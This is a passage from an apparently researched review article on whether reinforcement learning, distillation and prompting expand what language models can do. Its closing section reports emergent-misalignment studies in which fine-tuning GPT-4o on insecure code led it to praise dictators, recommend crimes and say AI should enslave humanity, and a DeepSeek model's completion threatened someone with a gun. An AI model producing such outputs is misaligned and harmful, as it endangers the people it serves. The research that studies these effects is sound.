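Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had done so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a set of tests. So guessing probably accounts for only a small part of the base models' advantage.

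Lucky guessing matters much more when there are few possible answers. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic modulo 11, with the eleven numbers renamed as arbitrary symbols. A random guess is right one time in eleven, so 64 guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time, and pass@64 would reveal almost nothing about reasoning.

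Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others did the reverse. The team taught one copy of the model only to work forwards through the steps. On the longer problems that asked for the starting number, it got 10.7% right before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterwards, not much better than guessing. Lucky answers must have earned rewards throughout training, but they didn't help the model find a working method.

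A copy that had learned to work both forwards and backwards at first chose between the methods more or less at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on the longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. Most of this gain came from choosing the right method, since both methods were in the supervised examples. But reinforcement learning also improved the methods themselves. A copy that knew only how to work backwards improved from 39% to 96% accuracy on starting-number problems when it trained on problems longer than any in its supervised examples, but training on the shorter ones didn't help.

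### Agents that look things up

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might do more for a model that acts over several rounds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion weights and a search tool. They varied the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt, $T$. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use it in a second search. Making more attempts doesn't solve the problem if each attempt allows only one search.

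The team trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and tested it on three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. On questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained agent answered 81 and the untrained agent answered 77. On questions that needed two independent searches, they answered 86 and 82 respectively. The third set, included as a control, was mathematics problems without the tool, and each agent solved 84. This result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do for mathematics, because the training contained none.

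On the sequential questions, the trained agent scored slightly lower with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but moved ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

The evidence for expansion is weak. After training, the agent solved five sequential questions it had missed before and missed one it had solved. If training had no effect and each of those six questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the trained and original agents each solved three that the other missed, which suggests how much chance alone can change which problems are solved. An agent that fails a question 64 times may also still be able to answer it, because an agent that answers correctly 1% of the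 time would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

Zhai and colleagues' own analysis suggests reweighting. Both agents stopped benefiting from extra rounds after two searches. The trained and base agents' solutions differed more in how the agents reasoned about what they retrieved than in what they searched for. In Li and Liu's terms, this could be tail reweighting that made a few answers reachable within 64 attempts.

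The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is clearer. A copy fine-tuned on worked examples for the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the sequential test questions. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning also made the agent's searches less varied, reducing the average number of distinct sequences in 64 attempts from 40 to 15.

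Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two copies learned, since both trained on the same questions. But one copy learned from worked examples that the team built from the dataset's annotations, while the other learned from its own attempts. Li and Liu argue that a fairer comparison would fine-tune a model on successful attempts selected by the reward. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether the problem was imitation or these particular examples.

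### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or fine-tuning one model on another's outputs, can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with a version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had fine-tuned on long solutions written by its much stronger R1 model. The distilled model still solved more problems than its base model as the number of attempts per problem grew, whereas the base model overtook a version trained with reinforcement learning.

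This is good evidence that supervised learning can create new abilities, at least in the smaller model. It doesn't show where the ability first came from. R1 had already gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, which could have created some of its skill or only made its pretrained skills reliable.

Distillation can help where reinforcement learning can't, because the teacher's solutions needn't be ones the student would ever sample. Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and compares their rewards. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

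$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) If one response in eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one scores about 2.6 and the rest about −0.4. Training then makes the correct response more likely.

If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the problem has no effect on what the model learns from the reward. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, all eight would fail 99.2% of the time. AlphaZero didn't face this difficulty, because it played against itself and every game of Go had a winner.

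In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to get past this obstacle. They sampled each model up to 256 times on every training problem to find those it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They then fine-tuned it on teacher solutions to 20 of these problems and ran reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to its current level. They repeated this cycle three times.

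Across five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems they had previously solved.

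Part of the gain probably came from the teacher's solutions, which reinforcement learning could then make more common. The comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of choosing suitable problems. Ordinary RLVR did help one model, Qwen3, raising its pass@256 on all three tests, in one case from 12% to 37%.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models, a DeepSeek model already trained for difficult reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Cut-off or badly formatted answers could produce such scores, so some of the 226 "new" solutions may reflect better answer formatting.

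### Combining skills the model already has

A cleaner test gives a model the parts of a solution but not their combination. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) does this with functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose $g$ reverses a string and $f$ doubles every letter. A model that has learned both functions can turn "cat" into "tac" and "tac" into "ttaacc", but may still fail when asked for $f(g(\text{cat}))$ directly.

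Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions by next-token training, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than any in its reinforcement learning. The skill also carried over to a different task where the model knew the individual operations but had not practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

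The result depends on what the reinforcement learning covers. Yuan and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for applying single functions became good at them but still couldn't combine them. They also dispute the pass@k evidence, because they found that a base model catches up only on tasks it could already do fairly well given enough attempts. One of Cai and colleagues' base models solved 94% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, within 256 attempts, which left few problems on which training could show that it had expanded the model's abilities.

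*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in tasks with data structures such as lists and search trees. The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on single operations, such as inserting an item, and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on those mixed sequences without harming performance on single operations.

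Small errors accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without an error only 74% of the time. A sequence can also lead to situations that rarely come up when a model practises one operation at a time. He and colleagues combine these two problems in a bound on the chance of failing a task with $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\epsilon.$$

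Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations. The factor $C_T$ is at least $T$ if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake, and it grows if the task leads to situations that were rare during practice. The bound explains why an excellent score on single operations gives little assurance of success on the whole task, though it does not imply that the model will fail.

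A related study of mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025), reports that after reinforcement learning, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual skills but failed in almost all cases when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. He et al. also found only modest gains on tasks that needed skills the models' training hadn't covered.

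Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a stricter limit. They ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems in which each answer fed into the next. Their model improved substantially if its supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had included no chains, even though the model could already solve the individual problems. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

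The difference in difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included simple combinations in training, and the model went on to handle longer ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three-part combinations, which a model with no experience of chains would seldom solve except by luck. Reinforcement learning might have worked if they had started with two-part combinations.

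### Complete solutions and component skills

In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Anqi Qu of the University of Oxford offers a more general explanation for the conflicting results. Qu argues that one can't say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first measuring two things about the starting model. The first, full-solution support, is how often the model already produces complete, correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The second, primitive coverage, is how well it performs the component skills when told which one to use and given the input. Qu measures coverage by the success rate of the weakest component, since one missing skill can ruin a solution.

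If both are high, the model is in the *amplification* regime, and reinforcement learning should mostly make existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues' results fit this regime. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them successfully, it is *composition-limited* and may need some composed examples or rewards for partial progress before reinforcement learning can help. If it lacks both, it is *acquisition-limited*, and developers probably need to teach the missing skills first, for example through midtraining. If a model solves whole problems but fails the tests of component skills, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong components or tested them badly.

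Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, with 10 becoming 0. Applying F and then G to 47210 gives 72104 and then 02104. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. A program checked every intermediate string, so a correct final answer reached through wrong steps didn't count. Qu gave copies of three small models different supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights.

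| Supervised training | Accuracy on F / G alone | pass@1 before → after RL | pass@64 before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 100 combined examples | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 0.3% → 17% | 3% → 38% |
| F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
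| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

The copy that had mastered both operations but never seen them combined learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After seeing 100 combined examples, it solved a few problems, and reinforcement learning could build on those. After 300, it could solve most problems before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning improved its success rate more with one attempt per problem than with 64, as Qu's account predicts for amplification.

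A Gemma model from Google with 1 billion weights also failed every test problem in 64 attempts after supervised training on F and G separately, but reinforcement learning then raised its average pass@1 to 48%. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes among 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Within the same experiment, Gemma therefore behaved like Yuan and colleagues' model and Qwen3 behaved like Krishnamurthy and colleagues', even though Gemma and Qwen3 had both mastered the component skills.

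The experiment gives much stronger evidence that full-solution support matters than that primitive coverage does. The Qwen3 copy trained on F and 300 combined examples scored 0% on G alone, yet it used G correctly inside some solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. The copy with perfect scores on both skills did not improve. Qu concedes that the experiments don't establish that measuring primitive coverage improves the predictions. Measuring it could still help a developer decide what to teach, but people would find it hard to agree on a list of components for real mathematics problems.

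Whether Gemma gained a new ability depends on how many attempts it gets. A user who makes 64 attempts would see the model always fail one type of problem before training and often solve it afterwards. With 128,000 attempts, a developer would find some correct solutions even before training, so training made existing solutions more common. It is therefore reasonable for Yuan and colleagues to call such a gain a new skill, and for Krishnamurthy and colleagues to describe reinforcement learning as selecting and improving existing methods.

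### Proofs that no corpus contained

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published the proof on October 26, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians hadn't proved it in three dimensions until 2025. The models can't have retrieved the proof of local smoothing from their training data, because nobody had found one before.

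But a new output doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. Finding out would require running the base model with the same tools, search method and budget as the trained one, which outsiders can't do without access to OpenAI's models.

Amplifying a model's ability to take small steps can amount to creating the ability to produce a long solution. Suppose a proof needs 200 good steps in a row, and a base model finds a good next step half the time. It would complete the proof about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 95% per step, it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. Training would have brought the whole proof within reach just by making each step more reliable.

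Search could have a similar effect without further training. If a program could recognise each good step, the base model would need about two tries per step, or 400 in all. Real research is much harder. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere useful, so a model also needs judgement about which ideas to pursue. It could learn this from mathematical papers during pretraining, from practice on problems during reinforcement learning, or both.

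Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but in strong cases they credit its combination with search, tools or other sources of information. This is a plausible explanation of the new proofs, though the proofs don't confirm it. It is hard to believe that a base model sampled a thousand times, with no other help, would have proved the local smoothing conjecture. Something added after pretraining very probably extended what the system could do, but the proof alone doesn't show how much was due to training and how much to search.

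## What a prompt alone can reach

A prompt can only bring out what a model's weights already allow. How much they allow is disputed. According to one set of theorems, the right text can make a single network compute anything a computer can. Another line of theory implies that no text will make a network trained on coin flips match one very simple target. These results don't conflict, because they describe different networks, and neither describes a commercial chatbot very closely.

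### Prompting as conditioning

Genewein and colleagues derive the limits of prompting from the way pretraining works. Imagine that each training sequence comes from some task $\tau$, chosen with probability $P(\tau)$, and that the network sees the sequence but not the name of the task. Its expected loss is lowest if it averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the text so far. With a prompt $s$ in front, the next token then has probability

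$$P(x_n \mid s, x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid s, x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid s, x_{<n})\, d\tau.$$

A network that predicts this way is a Bayesian predictor. The prompt steers it by changing the last factor, the probability of each task. For example, putting "English:" before a sentence and "French:" after it makes translation far more probable than other tasks. The character view uses the same formula with characters in place of tasks. Korbak and colleagues interpret reward training as conditioning too.

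A prompt can get a model to perform any single task to which pretraining gave some probability. A long enough sample of the task's output works, because it makes every other task improbable.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with coins. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is

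$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

Starting the input with 20 heads and 80 tails makes such a model imitate a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. It then predicts heads with probability 21/102, or about 0.206, and the next few flips barely change that.

Suppose the target is a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A few heads in a row are strong evidence for 0.8, so the right prediction climbs quickly and then stays just below 0.8. The table compares this prediction with the ideal predictions of the coin model.

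| Flips seen so far | Right prediction for the two-coin target | Coin model, no prefix | Coin model, prefix of 10 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.667 | 0.522 |
| 3 heads | 0.791 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 10 heads | just under 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.656 |

Without a prefix, the model overshoots after ten heads because it infers a coin even more lopsided than 0.8. No prefix of flips corrects this. For the model to start at 0.50, the prefix needs equal numbers of heads and tails, say $a$ of each. After one more head the model predicts $(a+2)/(2a+3)$, which is never more than 0.667 and falls as the prefix gets longer. A prefix can shift or narrow the model's distribution over the coin's bias, but it can't give that distribution the two peaks this target needs.

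The other limit is that a prompt can't reach a task to which pretraining gave zero probability, because evidence multiplies a task's probability and zero stays zero. If the coin model is given 100 flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails, it counts 50 heads and predicts 0.5 for the next flip, because it has no task in which the order matters. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training isn't new in this sense, since training included coins with very similar biases.

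A language model could probably handle the two-coin target, because a user can write that the coin is either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, and the corpus contains plenty of similar textbook exercises. Genewein and colleagues describe an artificial version, a pretraining mixture in which the model treats the prefix as a program that defines the target. With that pretraining, a prompt exists for any mixture of coins. They also consider an idealised predictor that gives some weight to every computable process. A prompt can make it approximate any computable target, but the prompt may have to be very long, and nobody knows whether short ones would work. The two-coin limit therefore matters most when the user can only show examples of the task, not describe it.

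### Soft prefixes and weight tuning

A network converts each token into a vector before processing it. Developers can skip the tokens and tune the vectors by gradient descent, which gives a soft prefix that needn't correspond to any text. Genewein and colleagues tested soft prefixes on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and on an LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time.

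On the 0.2 coin, a soft prefix of six vectors brought both networks to optimal predictions, but none of the 64 possible six-flip prefixes did. Under the formula, five tails and one head make the ideal model predict 0.25, six tails make it predict 0.125, and no six-flip prefix gives a value in between. A tuned vector can push the network's activations into states that no real sequence of flips would produce.

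On the two-coin target, no kind of prefix reached the optimum, and lengthening the soft prefix from 6 to 25 vectors didn't help. Tuning all the weights did reach it, as did LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, though the team tried LoRA only on the transformer. The theory doesn't strictly cover soft prefixes, because they aren't sequences that could have appeared in training, but it correctly predicted which target they would fail on.

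An experiment with untrained networks fits the theory less well. A soft prefix made a transformer with random weights predict nearly optimally on coins of every bias and fairly well on the two-coin target, although its predictions got worse soon after 50 flips, the length of the tuning sequences. An untrained LSTM hardly responded. The transformer had no pretraining from which a prefix could select a task. But the team had tuned the prefix on 256,000 sequences, and a prompt typed by a user is not trained in this way.

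### Theorems that a prompt can do anything

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that a single transformer can approximate every function in a very broad class, given the right soft prefix for each. The class consists of functions whose output changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the input. The proof divides inputs and outputs into a grid. For functions that turn one number between 0 and 1 into another, a grid with ten input points and ten output values allows $10^{10}$ possible functions. The proof constructs a transformer that contains all of them and uses the prefix to select which one to apply. The prefix needs only ten digits, one for the output at each input point, so it amounts to a table of answers.

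Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a more impressive result in *Ask, and it shall be given*, because it covers inputs of any length, which no finite table could. They built a transformer that executes a program given in the prompt. The program is written in a tiny language, with instructions to move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another line depending on the current symbol. The transformer writes out each step as it runs the program, and reads the earlier steps back to work out what is on the tapes. For every function that a computer can calculate, some prompt makes this one network calculate it. The written steps are essential, because without them a transformer can't even tell whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s.

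Both theorems prove that a suitable transformer exists. The researchers chose its weights for the purpose, and there is no particular reason to expect pretraining on text to produce them. Wang and colleagues found that when a single-layer transformer's weights are already fixed, there are simple datasets that no soft prefix of any length can make it reproduce. Text prompts can do no more than soft ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly notes that training may never find a solution even if the network could represent it.

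In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a prompt that makes Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a machine that can simulate any computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same for a Llama 4 model in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a machine with 1,857 rules. Each rule maps two symbols to one or two others, so the researchers could check every case. They removed the randomness from sampling so that the model gives the same answer each time and errors can't build up. A simple loop that moves along a growing string of symbols then turns the model into a general-purpose computer.

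Lewandowski and colleagues also showed this for networks with random weights. They trained an encoder and a decoder to translate the machine's symbols into inputs that the untrained network happened to process correctly. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) similarly proved that a randomly initialised transformer can almost surely simulate any other in a given class, given suitable input vectors. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model programmable in ordinary language rather than giving it its computing power.

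That seems right, but it is very little help in predicting what a given model can do for a user. A universal machine needs a program, so to make Llama 4 detect sarcasm this way, someone would have to write a sarcasm detector in machine code, which Llama 4 would merely execute, very slowly. Users want to know whether a plain instruction or a few examples will be enough. Universality doesn't settle that, since it also holds for a random network that responds to neither.

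Even when a good prompt exists, finding it may be hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a given transformer has a working text prompt of reasonable length is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and people often find useful prompts, so the paper's results on prompt length matter more in practice.

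If a model fails a task without a prompt, adding one much shorter than the required answers rarely makes it succeed. As a rough intuition, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens and $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens, so almost all of those answers have no ten-token prompt that produces them. A prompt much longer than the task will, with high probability, make the transformer give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues also show that good results on a set of examples carry over to new ones only if the number of examples is large relative to the prompt's length. A developer who tunes a 500-token prompt on 20 examples should therefore expect the prompt to do worse on new ones. But these results describe arbitrary tasks, while the tasks people care about have a lot of structure that a trained model may already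 represent. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating formal results to trained models a central challenge.

### New functions from examples

The Bayesian theory predicts that a network will learn from examples in its prompt only when the task belongs to a family included in its pretraining data. Small experiments can test this prediction.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers of about 10 million weights on sequences of points $x$ and values $f(x)$. In one experiment, half the functions were straight lines and half were waves. Given a few points from a new line or wave, the network recognised the type and fitted it well. When the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated but erratic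 if both contributed substantially. It also handled waves of fairly unusual frequency but failed on extreme ones, of which it had seen perhaps 100 in a billion training examples.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their tasks were linear functions of ten numbers, each defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space. They pretrained the network only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was small, the network did well on those directions and badly on others. Once the angle reached about 120°, the network did equally well in every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one.

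An ideal Bayesian predictor couldn't have done this, because it would always choose a direction from the training range. The networks did better outside that range because they departed from ideal Bayesian prediction. This is good evidence that the theory's second limit isn't strict for real networks, though they generalised only modestly beyond the training range. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, so only 6% were outside the range. However, Goddard and colleagues saw some success outside training ranges of 45° or wider, and a 45° range contains less than 1% of all directions.

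The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Least squares solves every linear problem whatever its direction, and the network performed similarly to it once the training tasks were varied enough. Fitting the sum of a line and a wave requires a method that isn't needed to fit either alone. On this reading, success on a new task depends on whether pretraining taught a procedure that also works there. Neither team tested language models, and Yadlowsky and colleagues couldn't get a token-based version of their experiment to train properly.

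### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists documented only recently, provides a test with real language models. It was practically absent from their training data, but it has a grammar book of about 500 pages. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned the book into a benchmark in which a model must translate between English and Kalamang using only materials in its prompt. The usual score, chrF, measures how much the short runs of letters in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

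*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports an early score of 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, and a later score of 59.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole grammar at once. The later score was higher than the human score, and the model seemed to have learned the language by reading a grammar.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and gave each to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used chrF++, a stricter score that also compares words, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

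| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the book's translated examples. Prompting with a selection of them about 800 tokens long gave a score of 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than prompting with the entire book. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a specialised translation model with 1.3 billion weights, using the book's sentences, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini prompted with the book. They found no evidence that Gemini made effective use of the grammatical explanations for translation.

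That conclusion is slightly too strong for the word-by-word notes, which mark grammatical roles such as the object of a verb. Adding these notes to plain example sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but the notes also translate each word, so the gain may have come from vocabulary. The explanations alone also doubled the score, perhaps because a discussion of grammar mentions many words and their meanings.

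This is what we would expect from the Bayesian theory. Web text contains many phrases next to their translations, so continuing that pattern is a familiar task. Text that applies a technical description of verb endings to a new sentence is much rarer.

If so, further training should help a model use such a prompt better. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models on eleven languages. Every prompt included dictionary entries and example sentences, usually with passages from a grammar, and the reward was the chrF score of the translation. They tested the models on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang. On these languages, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights averaged 18 before this training and 27 after it. A copy fine-tuned on the correct translations did better on the training languages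 but averaged only 9 on the new ones.

Without the materials in the prompt, the reward-trained model scored 12 on the new languages, no better than the untrained model. So it had learned to use a dictionary and examples rather than the languages themselves. Even after reinforcement learning, the grammar passages contributed least. Leaving them out of both training and testing lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the example sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary.

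*CL-bench* (Dou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for newer models. Its 1,899 tasks depend on specialist material supplied in the prompt, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. GPT-5.1, the best model on the benchmark at the time, solved 0.9% of a sample of the tasks without that material, so a good score can hardly come from memory. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of making better use of the material and found that they did little better than putting all of it in the prompt.

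### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Suppose a company wants its assistant to know that a fictional engineer, Mara Venn, designed the Oslin bridge. It can put this sentence in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. After fine-tuning, the assistant may be able to say what Mara Venn designed but not who designed the Oslin bridge.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. It also affects facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The next-token loss makes this less surprising. Training on the sentence about Mara Venn raises the probability of "Oslin bridge" after her name, but the loss on that sentence does not depend on the probability of her name after "Oslin bridge". When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can usually answer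 in either direction.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

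In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models generally drew more flexible inferences from the prompt, though there were exceptions, including some reversals that fine-tuned models got right when the fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. The team narrowed the gap by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This agrees with the Pangolin experiment described earlier, in which varied paraphrases of a description worked far better than copies.

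Weight tuning can therefore reach targets that no prefix can, as with the two coins, but still be the worse way to teach a model a fact. The coin experiments measured performance on the tuning task, while the reversal tests required something the tuning data didn't contain.

### Instructions against strong defaults

Some prompts fail even though the model clearly has the required ability. In Bayesian terms, the instruction has to outweigh a strong prior. Suppose a model initially treats the usual version of a task as 10,000 times more probable than an unusual one, and an instruction is 1,000 times more likely to appear with the unusual version. After the instruction, the usual version is still ten times more probable. This may explain GPT-4's trouble with the 12-letter shift cipher, since the 13-letter shift is much more common.

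In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked models to write as characters with an unlikely combination of traits, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards these characters than towards more typical ones, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead. Models trained with human feedback followed the instruction better but produced less varied views.

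Defaults can also make a model easier to steer in one direction than the other. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* by prompting models towards either end of various personality traits and opinions. Many models started closer to one end and moved more easily one way. A model that easily becomes more agreeable on request may therefore not become less agreeable as easily.

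The most striking failures involve images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), by An Vo and colleagues, tested whether leading models could count features in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models averaged 17% accuracy across seven kinds of picture. Telling them to check their answer, or to rely only on what was in the image, added about two percentage points. The models date from early 2025, so the accuracy figure is probably out of date, but the weak effect of the extra instructions fits the Bayesian account. People ask for careful counting about as often with ordinary pictures as with altered ones, so the request is hardly any evidence that this logo has four stripes.

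## How far narrow fine-tuning spreads

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for every task, so training on one subject can alter its behaviour on others. The best-known example involved fine-tuning on computer code.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humanity when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

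According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to eight selected, unrelated questions about 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose these eight because they showed interesting behaviour. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, which is a fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

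In the most informative control, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a security class. Training on this version caused little broad misalignment, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. The request also matters, because it implies why the assistant wrote the code.

Costa and Vicente also asked their four models the eight questions and scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

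| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Every model did much worse after training on insecure code. But Qwen3 also lost 11 points after training on secure code, about a third of what it lost after training on insecure code, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the drop.

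Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted this general damage by comparing each insecure-code model with a copy trained on secure code. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models on sentence openings that didn't invite a harmful ending. In one opening, someone the speaker had trusted betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion had the speaker end the friendship after training on secure code, but threaten the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

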